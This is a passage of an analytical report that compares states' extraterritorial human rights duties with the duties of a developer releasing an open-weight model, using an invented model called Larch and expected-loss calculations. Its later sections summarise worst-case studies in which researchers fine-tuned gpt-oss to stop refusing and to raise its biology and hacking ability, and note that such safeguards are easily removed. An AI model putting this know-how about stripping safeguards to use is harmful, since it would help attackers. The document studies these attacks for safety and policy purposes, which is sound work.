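Some human rights bodies have gone further. As Völkerrechtsblog's *Positive Obligations, Extraterritoriality, and the Kind of Society We Want* (2024) recounts, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has accepted jurisdiction where a state effectively controls private activities that cause harm abroad. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, has accepted it where a state can save the lives of people who have "a special relationship of dependency" with it. The Strasbourg court refused to extend jurisdiction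 in *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and Others* (2024), where applicants argued that a group of European states owed them duties because of the states' greenhouse gas emissions. The court held that a state doesn't gain jurisdiction over people abroad merely by being "capable of taking a decision or action impacting the applicant's situation".

Besson's *Due Diligence and Extraterritorial Human Rights Obligations* makes a principled case for that refusal. She separates control over the person who has the right from control over the source of the harm. A state that could regulate a polluting company controls the source, but it may have no relationship with the people downstream in another country. Besson thinks human rights depend on such a relationship, and that a mere ability to harm people doesn't create one. If that ability were enough, human rights law would become a general law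 of preventing harm. She still thinks states should have to regulate such companies, but she would base that duty on environmental law, or on responsibilities that states share for human rights everywhere, which individual victims cannot enforce as their own rights.

The legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova has a different objection to basing jurisdiction on cause and effect. Protecting people usually means choosing between interests. More policing may mean less privacy, and voters in a democracy have some say in that choice. When a foreign state has to protect people who can't vote there, it is unclear whose values should decide. This seems a good reason for caution about duties to regulate daily life abroad. It is a weak objection to a duty to rescue someone from immediate danger or a duty not to kill them, because communities don't reasonably differ about those duties.

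### Three designs for the duty to secure

Milanović and Papić compare three ways of linking a state's duty to secure rights to its situation. In an all-or-nothing design, a state owes the full duty in areas it effectively controls and none elsewhere. In a graded design, which they associate with the legal scholar Yuval Shany, a state's duties grow and shrink with its actual capacity to fulfil them. In a title-based design, which the court adopted in *Ilaşcu*, a state keeps residual duties in territory it no longer controls because the territory is still legally its own.

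A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. Rebels have seized a province of a state called Arden and jailed a journalist there. Arden has no troops in the province, but it supplies its electricity and meets the rebels every month. A neighbouring state, Brenn, has no legal claim to the province. It sells the rebels most of their fuel, which gives it influence over them but not control.

| Design | What the duty rests on | What Arden owes the journalist | What Brenn owes the journalist |
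| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All or nothing | Effective control of the area | Nothing | Nothing |
| Graded by capacity | Actual influence | To use the talks and perhaps the electricity supply | To use its fuel sales, and possibly to do more than Arden |
| Residual duty from title | Legal title to the territory | To raise the case at the talks and try to regain the province | Nothing |

The table covers only the duty to secure. If Milanovic is right about the duty to respect, neither state may send agents to beat up the journalist, whichever design applies. The all-or-nothing design would then be less harsh than it looks, because a state that loses all control of a place would still have to keep its own agents from doing harm there.

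Milanović and Papić reject the title-based design. They argue that it has no basis in the text of the Convention and that it muddles the meaning of jurisdiction, which can be either the right to exercise power or the actual exercise of it but can't coherently be both. They prefer the factual meaning because it covers states that invade, abduct or kill without any right to do so, which a court would struggle to hold to account if it looked for legal title.

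They also think that residual duties achieve little. Whether Moldova regains Transdniestria depends on politics and hardly at all on judges, and in *Ilaşcu* Moldova only had to show that it wanted the region back. The duty to help individuals is more concrete, but the separatists, who are usually hostile, decide whether any help gets through. This objection is weaker than the first. A duty that is easy to perform can still be worth having, and for the four prisoners it could matter a lot whether their government mentioned them at the talks. The small benefit justifies keeping the duty modest but does not obviously justify abolishing it.

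Milanović and Papić's remaining objection is that a court can't enforce a duty based on title to territory without deciding who has the title. To find that Ukraine had broken a residual duty to someone in Crimea, the court would have to rule that Crimea is Ukrainian. It can hold Russia responsible without that ruling, because Russia controls the peninsula. Milanović and Papić don't mind if the court angers Russia, but they doubt that doing so is worthwhile for so little practical gain. This is a serious problem for a court in Strasbourg, but it doesn't arise where nobody disputes the fact on which the residual duty depends.

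They favour the all-or-nothing design for its clarity. A state knows that if it controls an area, it owes the people there full protection, and the test is essentially the same at home and abroad. They admit that the design will sometimes excuse a state that could have helped, as in *Ilaşcu*, but they expect such cases to be rare. They give no count of these cases, and governments that have lost territory often keep some money, trade or contacts they could use. Because the whole duty depends on whether a state controls the area, governments also have a strong reason to understate their control, as the applicants in *Al-Skeini* feared.

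The graded design avoids both the gap and the argument over title. Its drawback, for Milanović and Papić, is that it removes the threshold altogether. Judges would have to decide in each case how much influence a state had and what it should have done with it, and they would often disagree. No formula would settle in advance whether Arden must threaten to cut off a whole province's electricity to free one journalist. *Al-Skeini* and *Sargsyan* suggest that the problem is partly manageable, since judges there had to decide what was reasonable in dangerous conditions even after they had found jurisdiction. But in those cases the state at least knew that it had to do something.

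The Strasbourg court has not taken Milanović and Papić's advice. In *Mozer v. the Republic of Moldova and Russia* (2016), it reaffirmed Moldova's residual duties by 16 votes to 1. Its decisions combine parts of all three designs. A state that controls an area has the full set of duties there, a state whose agents control a person has some duties to that person, and a state that has lost control of territory to someone else must do what it still can.

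### Trying to regain control

The most contested part of a residual duty is the duty to try to regain control. Besson treats it as settled that a state which has lost jurisdiction over part of its territory must use due diligence, or reasonable care, to regain it. In her account, due diligence applies when a state foresaw a harm, or should have foreseen it, and had a reasonable capacity to intervene. It is a standard of conduct rather than of outcome, so Moldova doesn't breach it merely because separatists still control Transdniestria.

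Besson holds that human rights duties arise only within a state's jurisdiction, and that jurisdiction requires effective control. This makes it unclear where the duty to regain control comes from, since it begins when effective control ends. One could trace it to the state's legal title, as the court did in *Ilaşcu*, but that brings back the difficulties Milanović and Papić describe. One could also trace it to the time when the state was still in control and owed the residents protection. On that view, the duty to try to restore control is part of the earlier duty to protect them.

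Carrying out the duty can also conflict with a state's other aims. Ganna Yudkivska, a former Strasbourg court judge whom Milanović and Papić quote, notes that *Ilaşcu* required Moldova both to refrain from supporting the separatists and to bargain with them for the prisoners. Bargaining normally means offering something, such as economic help, which would strengthen the regime Moldova was supposed to displace. A government may therefore have to choose between freeing four prisoners and regaining its territory.

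The court required only measures that were in Moldova's power and in accordance with international law, so the duty to regain control doesn't permit a state to use every means of doing so. Moldova also lost Transdniestria in fighting that it tried to win, so *Ilaşcu* doesn't settle what Moldova would have owed the prisoners if it had chosen to hand the region over, knowing that it could never get it back.

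## Sorting a developer's duties into the two kinds

Larch's developer gave up control by choice, unlike Moldova. Sorting its safety duties into two kinds helps establish what it must still do. Duties to respect are those it can meet by governing its own conduct. Duties to secure are those that a loss of control can make impossible to meet.

### The usual duties

Testing Larch before release belongs under respect because it serves the duty not to release something harmful. Drivers check their brakes before a trip for a similar reason, to avoid running people over. Sorting the duties by whether they require a developer to act or to hold back would misplace testing, because testing is an action.

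| Duty | Kind | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing before release | Respect | Without the results, the developer can't know whether releasing would do harm |
| Truthful documentation | Respect | The statements are the developer's own |
| The decision to release | Disputed | Releasing is the developer's act, but other people's choices may come between it and the harm |
| Monitoring use | Secure | It guards against what users do |
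| Correction and withdrawal | Respect for copies the developer runs or still hands out, secure for copies others hold | Running or handing out a model is the developer's own act |
| Warning | Partly each | Correcting its own statements is respect, and seeking out people at risk is secure |

The duty to correct a flaw can be of either kind, depending on which copy needs correcting. If the developer leaves hosted Larch running after day 60, it is knowingly using its own computers to generate commands that send customers' passwords away. The same reasoning applies to its download page, because anyone who downloads Larch on day 61 gets a file with a known flaw from the developer itself. The developer could take that file down or label it without having power over anyone else. Repairing copies that people downloaded before day 60 falls under securing.

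Warnings can be sorted in a similar way. Suppose the model card recommends Larch for work as an agent. This was an honest mistake on day 0, but from day 60 the developer knows the advice is dangerous. Correcting the card is part of telling the truth, but writing to every third-party host goes beyond that.

Monitoring can also conflict with the duty to respect, because a developer that reads its customers' conversations intrudes on their privacy. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* (2025), a guide from a consultancy that advises companies on social issues, warns that safety measures can create their own human rights risks.

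### Whether the harm is the publisher's own doing

Suppose a developer publishes weights, runs no service and takes down its download page when someone reports a flaw. Apart from being truthful, nearly all of its duty to respect concerns the decision to publish. Publishing seems to fall under the duty to respect because the developer uploads the file itself and can refrain without controlling anybody. But the file harms nobody until someone else downloads and uses it, which suggests a duty to secure.

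Milanovic would make only the duty to secure depend on control. If publishing a dangerous model is read as falling under that duty, the developer can argue that it never controlled the criminals who used the model and so owed their victims nothing.

Publishing a model is an act rather than an omission, but that doesn't by itself make the harm others cause with it the developer's doing. A shop that sells a ladder to a burglar also acts, and few people would call the burglary the shop's doing.

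Some cases can be sorted by how foreseeable the harm is. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that removing an open-weight model's safeguards takes little expertise or money, so the publisher can be nearly certain that somebody will do it. A 2022 report to the UN Human Rights Council states that technology companies must anticipate and address harms from the use of their products, and its examples of misuse include an employer who uses social networking tools to intimidate staff.

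Foreseeability alone is too broad a standard, though, because anyone who sells kitchen knives can foresee a stabbing. It matters how specific the warning signs are. If tests show that Larch lets a beginner write working ransomware, the developer can foresee that particular harm, but if decent tests miss the password flaw, it can foresee only that some flaw will probably turn up.

How much a release adds to the existing danger also matters. Before a government blocks a release, Buytaert wants clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other available tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that dangerous, but he expected one eventually. He means this test for the exceptional step of blocking a model, and a developer can have duties even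 when a model is much less dangerous than that. But comparing a model with what people can already get is useful for lesser harms too.

In an invented example, criminals carry out 200 ransomware attacks a year with existing tools. The year after Larch's release, they carry out 210 and use Larch in 90 of them. If nothing else changed, the release added only 10 attacks, and the other 80 involving Larch would have happened anyway. It is much easier to attribute the 10 added attacks to the developer than all 90, though nobody could identify which 10 they were.

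The most common defense is that someone else chose to do the harm. Buytaert applies it to Drupal, whose developers aren't responsible merely because somebody runs a fraudulent website on their code. But he also mentions that in many US states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone, even though the customer chose to drive.

A publisher would have a weak defense if it argued that a bartender can see who is drunk, while it can't see who downloads its model. The defense is weak because a bar that left its bottles on the street overnight couldn't excuse itself by saying that it hadn't seen who drank them.

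Under the law on complicity, an accomplice can also be guilty of a crime that someone else committed. The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), the main international standard for companies, summarize the test in international criminal law as "knowingly providing practical assistance or encouragement that has a substantial effect" on a crime. Few publishers would meet that test, because knowing that some stranger will misuse a model is much less specific than knowing about a particular crime. But the test shows that people who knew enough and helped enough can be responsible even when someone else later chose to do wrong.

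The decision to publish falls under the duty of respect when tests the developer ran, or should have run, point to a serious harm that publishing would substantially increase. Otherwise, what others do with the model falls under the duty of securing.

| Case | What the developer could foresee | What publishing adds | Better reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests show that Larch helps beginners write ransomware better than any tool they can get | The particular harm | A lot | Respect |
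| Other open-weight models already give the same help | The particular harm | Little | Secure |
| Reasonable tests miss the password flaw | Only that some flaw was likely | A new danger to people who run Larch | Secure |
| The developer finds the password flaw and publishes anyway without mentioning it | The particular harm | A new danger to people who run Larch | Respect |
| A modifier trains Larch on a private collection of attack code | Only that modifications were likely | Less than the modifier adds | Secure |

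The kind of duty should depend on matters of degree such as "substantially", even though this can leave a developer unsure before it publishes which kind it has. A rule that ignored degree would be worse, because it would either make every publisher answerable for every later crime or excuse the developer in the first row, which knew exactly what it was giving away.

### What the United Nations asks of companies

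Companies have a responsibility to "respect" human rights under the UN's principles, and part of that responsibility is what this report has been calling a duty to secure. The principles give states the duty to protect people from abuses by companies. Shany (2025), in *Big Tech Companies' Obligations under International Human Rights Law*, notes that they give companies no responsibility to protect or fulfil rights. But the principles use "respect" more broadly than courts do when applying the word to states. Under the principles, a company's activities include its omissions, and the company should also try to prevent some harms to which it has not contributed.

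What a company should do depends on its connection to the harm, and BSR gives an AI example of each.

| Connection | BSR's example | What the company should do | Must it help to provide a remedy? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It causes the harm | A security firm builds an AI surveillance tool and uses it on dissidents | Stop or prevent the harm | Yes |
| It contributes to the harm | A supplier knowingly sells an AI developer data full of discriminatory content | Stop contributing, and use its leverage to reduce the remaining harm as far as possible | Yes |
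| It is only linked to the harm | Bad actors get past a chatbot's robust safeguards and use it for disinformation | Use its leverage, and try to increase it if it has too little | No, though it may choose to |

The Guiding Principles define leverage as the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever causes the harm. A company without enough leverage may be able to gain more by offering training or other incentives, or by working with other companies. This standard is more demanding than "ought implies can", under which a party that can't act has no duty to. Larch's developer might be unable to persuade one large host to install the fix, but it could offer engineers to help, or ask other model developers that deal with the host to press it too.

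If all this fails, the company should consider ending the relationship. John Ruggie (2016), who led the drafting of the principles, wrote in a letter that this must be an option, especially when the abuse is severe and nothing improves within a reasonable time. A host can end the relationship by closing an account, but a publisher of weights has no equivalent, because someone who already has the file no longer needs the publisher. Milder forms of pressure often depend on the threat to leave, so publishing weights weakens those too.

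The standard is also hard to apply to some downloaders. A company is linked to a harm through a "business relationship", which the principles define broadly enough to include any entity directly linked to the company's products. A third-party host clearly qualifies. It is a stretch to say a developer has a business relationship with an anonymous criminal who downloaded a free file, though BSR treats a chatbot developer as linked to what strangers do after getting past its safeguards.

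The responsibility applies to companies of every size. A small company may use simpler procedures unless it can do severe harm, so a ten-person lab that publishes a very dangerous model can't use them. A company that can't deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe harms and those that would become impossible to remedy if it waited, so a publisher has reason to do its most careful work before uploading a model.

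The UN principles are less favorable to publishers when it comes to benefits, because a company's good works don't offset a failure to respect rights. BSR concludes that companies may not simply weigh benefits against risks. This conflicts with the earlier rule that a developer should be responsible for the harm only if publishing was unreasonable given both harm and benefit. Under the principles, the benefit to researchers of studying Larch doesn't cancel the harm to a ransomware victim.

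The conflict is partly about method. BSR allows a company to weigh one right against another, such as access to information against safety, and asks whether restricting a right is necessary and whether a milder restriction would be enough. A publisher could therefore defend itself by citing people's rights to information and privacy, but not simply by adding up the total benefit to society.

The principles don't bind companies directly. Shany calls them "soft law", and critics complain that they rely too much on goodwill. Governments have been negotiating a treaty with more force. Its July 2023 draft would require states to make companies prevent abuses by third parties that the companies control, manage or supervise. This is a much higher threshold than leverage. Customers of a fine-tuning service might well meet it, because the developer can inspect and refuse their work, but a developer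 that publishes its model doesn't control or supervise the people who download it.

### How B-Tech applies this to AI

B-Tech is a project of the UN human rights office that works out what the Guiding Principles mean for technology companies. In a 2020 paper on the use of products after sale, B-Tech expects companies to examine their own practices and to influence partners, peers and others (summarized in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use*, 2020). B-Tech followed it with papers on generative AI in 2023.

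The line between contributing to a harm and being linked to it matters most to a publisher, since only a contributor must help to provide a remedy. BSR reports that B-Tech considers whether a company made the harm possible, for example by supplying a component that turns out to be critical, whether it encouraged the harm through its design or marketing, and whether it knew, or had reason to know, of the danger and did nothing.

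In BSR's example, the chatbot developer counts as merely linked to the disinformation because its safeguards were robust. Safeguards that anyone with the weights can remove are hard to call robust, and every publisher knows they can be removed. By B-Tech's factors, publishing a model that is safe only while its safeguards stay in place looks more like contributing to the harm. A publisher whose model has little dangerous ability in the first place has a much better claim to be merely linked. BSR doesn't draw this conclusion about open weights, and it admits that the line between contributing and being linked is blurred and can shift over time.

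Judging whether a publisher did enough also requires a benchmark, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standards for when developers should release advanced models openly. Most of the evidence about what a developer knew is in its own files, which may be one reason to take seriously a UN working group's call to put the burden of proof on AI providers (recorded in GCHRAGD's *Working Group on Transnational Corporations*, 2025).

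Newer guidance keeps the same framework. In 2026 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, published voluntary guidance on responsible AI. According to the law firm Freshfields, companies following it should consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, then assess whether they cause, contribute to or are linked to the harm. Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026) reports that the OECD said at a B-Tech panel in Geneva in July 2026 that the framework companies need already exists, and that the problem is applying and enforcing it consistently. That seems right for most companies. For publishers of weights, the framework is also incomplete, because it assumes a relationship that the company can threaten to end.

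### Day 60 under the three treaty designs

The three designs for a state's duty to secure rights have different implications for the copies of Larch that other people hold. A developer's own servers correspond to the territory a state effectively controls. The design based on legal title has no exact equivalent, but the closest is authorship, under which the developer keeps a residual duty because Larch is its model.

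| Situation on day 60 | All or nothing | Graded by capacity | Residual duty from authorship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer knows which hosts run Larch | It owes nothing for their copies | It must warn them and help them install the fix | It must warn them and help them install the fix |
| The developer deleted its list of hosts last month | It owes nothing for their copies | It must post a public warning, and perhaps little more | It must also try to find the hosts again |
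| Another company makes the program that most private users run Larch with, and could show them a notice | That company owes nothing | That company must show the notice | That company owes nothing |

The all-or-nothing design gives the strangest result in the first row, where the developer has a list of hosts and could send them a warning in a minute, but has no duty to do so. The duty to respect makes this less harsh, because the developer must still correct its model card and stop handing out the flawed file. But a host that never looks at the page again would not see the correction. The design would be as clear here as it is for states, but it would have the serious drawback of excusing developers from a useful step that takes very little effort.

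In the second row, the graded design rewards the developer for deleting its list. One could fix this by holding the deletion against the developer, as with other control given up by choice, but the design based on authorship doesn't need that fix.

In the third row, the graded design does better if the only aim is to reach as many users as possible. But that design gives a duty to a company that had no part in making Larch, and by the same reasoning to anyone else with a large audience. Legal scholars disagree about whether a state's influence over corporations similarly gives it a duty to control them. Olivier De Schutter argued in 2016 that states already had a duty to control the corporations they can influence, wherever these operate. Methven O'Brien (2016), in *The Home State Duty to Regulate TNCs Abroad*, replies that this misreads existing law, and defends the UN's position that states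 may regulate their companies' conduct abroad but human rights treaties don't generally require them to.

Even De Schutter's version requires a formal connection as well as influence. His proposed treaty would cover companies that are registered in a state or have their main place of business or central administration there. That connection would determine which state has the duty, and that state's influence would determine what it has to do. The same combination works well for Larch. The developer has a duty because it made and released the model, and the means it still has determine what the duty requires. The program's maker could help, and perhaps should, but it wouldn't owe Larch's users what the developer owes them.

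### How far the comparison with states holds

Shany explains that human rights law developed after 1945 to limit state power, and that nearly all its mechanisms are built around states rather than companies. One reason he gives for expecting more of large technology companies than of other businesses is that their continuing relationship with users puts them in a unique position to protect users' rights. That reason applies to a company that hosts a model, but much less to one whose users download a file and never deal with the company again.

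The duty to respect passes this test easily, because a company can refrain from harmful acts just as a state can. A full duty to secure doesn't transfer to a developer, because it has no police or courts, and nobody elected it to choose between safety and privacy for the public.

With AI, there is also less risk that nobody will be responsible. The Strasbourg court gave Azerbaijan full responsibility for a ruined village partly because otherwise nobody would have had any. When a developer can't protect people, their governments still have to. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, the UN human rights office said explicitly in a June 2026 report that states must regulate companies all along the AI chain, from developers to infrastructure providers.

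Losing control of published weights is unlike losing territory. A government that loses a province to separatists no longer holds it, and regaining it would end the problem. The developer of Larch still has its own copy, however many other people have one, and getting one copy back would leave the rest where they were. A duty to try to regain control therefore requires almost nothing of a developer that has published its weights. At most, the developer could ask hosts to accept its corrections automatically.

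States usually lose control of territory against their will. Moldova got lighter duties after losing a war, but a developer that published its weights chose to give up control, so it can't automatically claim the same leniency. The comparison holds up much better for a developer whose weights were stolen.

Treaty rights belong to particular people, such as the four prisoners in Transdniestria, whose cases Moldova could have raised. On day 0 nobody can name the people Larch will harm, and even afterward nobody could identify the 10 ransomware attacks in the example that wouldn't have happened without it. Besson would say that human rights law is the wrong place for the publisher's duty, because the publisher controlled a source of danger but had no relationship with the victims. This is a good reason not to give each victim a treaty-style claim against the publisher, but it doesn't remove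 the duty. The Guiding Principles ask companies to assess potential harm to groups that may be affected. Neither that assessment nor ordinary safety rules require knowing who the victims will be.

The comparison between Moldova and Larch's developer is weakest on legal title. Moldova has a legal right to govern Transdniestria, whereas the developer may have licensed away most of its rights in the weights. If the residual duty depended on ownership, a generous license would shrink it, which makes no sense when the danger is the same. It is better to base the duty on the developer's having created the danger. Someone who digs a pit on common land should put up a fence or a sign, even though they don't own the land.

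On this basis, the residual duty still holds after the comparison and no longer depends on legal title. But authorship can also be disputed, because modifiers merge models. A popular model might combine Larch with four others. If the merged model leaks passwords, its users may not know which of the five caused the leak, and Larch's developer may not know that the merged model exists. Requiring the developer to repair a model it didn't build would be unreasonable. The developer can still state in its public warning that models made from Larch may have the same flaw, and describe how to test for it.

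## Setting the duties that fall before release

On day 60, some copies of Larch are out of its developer's reach, but before release the developer has the only copy, whether it plans to host the model or publish it. It can test Larch, retrain it, delay its release or never release it. Its tests may miss a flaw that nobody yet knows how to look for, but even then it can wait. A developer that releases a model it should have held back therefore can't claim that it was unable to act.

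The developers of a hosted Larch and an open one have the same powers on day 0, but both know that their powers will differ on day 60. The open model's developer therefore has a reason to take more care on day 0. Similarly, a newspaper checks its printed front page more carefully than its website because it can correct the website in a minute.

### What a mistake costs when nobody can undo it

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 5% chance that Larch has a serious hidden flaw, and that the flaw would do harm worth 1,000 if nobody stopped it. The developer of a hosted Larch can withdraw the model when the flaw comes to light, which averts 80% of the harm. Withdrawing an open Larch averts none. The expected loss is the chance of the flaw multiplied by the harm that withdrawal doesn't avert:

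Hosted: 0.05 × 1,000 × (1 − 0.80) = 10

Open: 0.05 × 1,000 × (1 − 0) = 50

The developer could spend two more months on tests. The delay would cause losses of 20, counting the developer's lost income and what users lose by waiting. If the flaw exists, the tests have a 60% chance of finding it, in which case the developer fixes it.

| | Hosted model | Open weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss without the tests | 10 | 50 |
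| Loss that the tests prevent | 6 | 30 |
| Cost of the delay | 20 | 20 |
| Net gain from testing | −14 | 10 |
| Expected loss that remains after testing | 4 | 20 |

Only the open model is worth delaying, even though the calculation doesn't penalize openness or assume that publishers are careless. The last row also shows that giving two models the same tests doesn't make them equally safe, because an open Larch that has passed the tests still carries twice the expected loss of a hosted Larch that skipped them.

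With these costs, testing the open model is worthwhile when the chance of a flaw is above 3.3%, and testing the hosted model only when it is above 16.7%. The second threshold is five times the first because withdrawing the hosted model still leaves a fifth of the harm.

The result depends on the figures, though. Publishing corrected weights does help some users, and if it averted 40% of the harm, the open model's expected loss would be 30. The tests would prevent 18 of that, less than the 20 lost through delay, so the delay would no longer be worthwhile. Corrected weights could avert that share of the harm from the password flaw, but they are very unlikely to do so for a flaw that helps criminals.

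The hosted figure holds only if the host notices trouble quickly. A host that never looks at its logs might avert only 20% of the harm. Its expected loss would then be 40, and the tests would prevent 24 of that, so it should run them too. A developer can claim the lighter duty before release only if it will use its control afterward.

Two months is also a long time in this market, and would have nearly doubled Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag behind proprietary models. But a developer that waits can still publish later, with better information. *Beyond the Binary* describes open weights as having "no undo button", because a developer can't reverse their release.

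### Testing what others can make of the model

An ordinary safety test counts how often a model refuses dangerous requests, but users can remove the tendency to refuse from a model with open weights. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

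The researchers first trained the model further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, with no loss of general ability. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it a web browser and practice material, including laboratory instructions with mistakes that another model had inserted for it to find. For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

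OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model it had rated below "High". In biology, a model reaches that level when it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On four tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, the two models scored about the same on average.

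The hacking practice barely helped. The original model had never refused those tasks, and it mostly failed by managing its time badly or giving up too soon. In the more realistic tests, which imitate a whole computer network, no model succeeded without hints.

One of the biology tests shows why counting refusals isn't enough. The test requires written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the extra training it scored above OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A developer that published only the first score would have made the model look harmless.

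OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach "High" in either field even after this training, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company then published the weights. OpenAI was judging its own product, although SecureBio's part in the tests makes the conclusion slightly more credible. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly simple tools and small training datasets, so a real attacker might get further.

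This kind of testing partly answers an objection from Toh and Jain, who argue that testing a model tells us little about the versions other people will make from it. A developer that deliberately builds the worst version it can has some idea of how dangerous those versions could be. But attackers' methods improve while the weights stay the same. The study estimated what an attacker could do with gpt-oss using the methods of 2025, and people will still have the model in 2028, when they can use newer methods. A publisher should therefore leave a margin below the level it considers dangerous, rather than publish a model because it narrowly passes.

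In 2025, every model that Wallace and colleagues tested was well below "High" in hacking. Since then, as AISI's tests showed, open-weight models have come within months of hosted ones in cyberattack skills, and those skills have grown quickly. A developer therefore can't rely on the gpt-oss result for a newer model, but it can repeat the experiment.

Worst-case testing is expensive to repeat properly, which is a problem for small developers. Tse and colleagues nonetheless treat it as a necessary step before publishing the most capable open weights. That seems right for models near the frontier, whose developers have already spent a great deal on training, but it would be excessive for a small model that translates recipes.

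### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Safeguards that a developer adds after training mostly teach a model not to use information it has learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to stop models from learning dangerous biology.

They made a list of suspicious terms from a collection of biology papers and searched the training data for documents containing at least two of them. About 92% of the documents had fewer than two and were kept. A small AI model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could then classify the rest to determine which to remove. This second step used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. A stricter version of the filter skipped the model and removed every document containing at least two of the terms.

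The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered or unfiltered data. They then attacked the filtered models with 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (short fragments of text) from biology papers. The filtered models still did poorly on questions about biological threats, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Filtering also caused no visible loss of ability in other subjects.

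Ordinary fine-tuning didn't undo the protection either. When the researchers trained the models on Wikipedia articles, the filtered ones still lacked the knowledge that filtering had kept out, while the leading safeguard of the other kind quickly stopped working. This matters for users like the insurer that accidentally weakens Larch's safeguards by fine-tuning it on polite letters, because training on letters can't supply that knowledge.

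But a model can use information it hasn't learned if someone supplies it. The filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. The researchers point out that someone who can find the passage could read it themselves. This is only partly reassuring, because a capable model could find, explain and combine many passages. A second safeguard helped with supplied passages, but no defence the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

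The models were also very small by current standards. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights, and the same filter may not work as well at that size. The questions tested factual knowledge related to biological threats, and making a weapon takes much more than that.

OpenAI had a less encouraging result with gpt-oss, for which it cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose developers had made no such cut. Halving the material apparently made little difference, perhaps because a model can learn the same facts from the half that remained.

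Casper and colleagues reviewed these and other experiments. Filtering seems to work when a developer removes a whole scientific field, but not when it targets a narrow topic or a general tendency such as rudeness. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. For Larch, filtering might keep out knowledge of dangerous viruses, but it would probably do nothing about the password flaw, which is a behavior rather than a piece of knowledge.

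Filtering also has to happen before training, which may be months before day 0. A developer that trains Larch as a hosted model and later decides to publish it has missed its best chance to filter. It could still retrain the model at great expense or keep hosting it, so it can't excuse publishing an unfiltered model by saying that the time for filtering had passed. A developer that might publish a model should therefore prepare the training data as if it will.

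### Releasing in stages

A developer can learn a good deal about a model by hosting it for a while before publishing the weights. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI first let selected security partners test the model, then gave more people access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

Suppose that Larch's developer hosts it for two months instead of running more tests, and that customers' use brings the flaw to light half the time. When it does, the developer withdraws the model and 80% of the harm never happens. The expected loss is then

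0.05 × (0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 1,000) = 30,

compared with 50 for publishing at once. The delay might cost only 10 this time, because customers can use the hosted version while they wait. The developer prevents a loss of 20 at a cost of 10, which is as good a bargain as the tests.

Staged release works only for flaws that show up in hosted use. Customers could well run into the password flaw, but they won't discover what criminals can do with Larch after stripping its safeguards, because nobody outside the company can strip them yet. Staged release therefore can't replace the kind of testing OpenAI did.

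The developer must also be willing to stop the release. A stage with a fixed end date, like Kimi K3's two weeks as a hosted model, is useful for fixing small problems, but promising the date makes it harder to stop for a large one.

### Stricter thresholds for open weights

Many developers set thresholds in advance for the level of dangerous ability at which they must add safeguards or hold a model back. Tse and colleagues argue that these thresholds should be lower if the developer intends to publish the model's weights. More people can access and alter an open model, and nobody can supervise all of its uses. Their position is a notable concession because Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, publishes its own models' weights.

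One framework sorts open-weight models into three zones. A developer may publish a model in the green zone, which is acceptable even after someone strips its safeguards. The developer should release a yellow-zone model in stages or limit who can download it, and should suspend the release of a red-zone model. The zones for hosted models are similar, but the developer has more ways to manage a yellow-zone model, such as checking customers' identities and filtering the model's answers.

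The framework doesn't specify how much lower the thresholds should be, but the Larch example suggests one way to work it out. Suppose a rule-maker will accept an expected loss of up to 20 from any release. A hosted Larch could then have up to a 10% chance of the flaw (0.10 × 200 = 20), while an open Larch could have only a 2% chance (0.02 × 1,000 = 20). The same standard therefore makes the limit five times as strict for the open model. At 5%, only the hosted model passes. Two months of tests reduce the chance to 2%, which just meets the limit for the open model.

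Tse and colleagues would also let thresholds change as society's defences improve. For example, a model that contains some dangerous biological knowledge does less harm if companies that make DNA to order check what customers order. A developer that withholds a model may therefore be able to publish it later without changing it.

### Added risk and the moving baseline

Publishers often defend releasing a model by arguing that it adds little risk. Researchers usually call this added risk marginal risk, which is the harm people could do with the new model minus the harm they could do without it. Withholding a model prevents only that difference.

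Wallace and colleagues gave more weight to added risk than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company couldn't step in after publishing gpt-oss. They compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. On most biology tests, at least one of those models already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, so they concluded that publishing it would add little risk. They hadn't given the other models the same malicious training as gpt-oss, so the comparison may have overstated how much more capable gpt-oss was.

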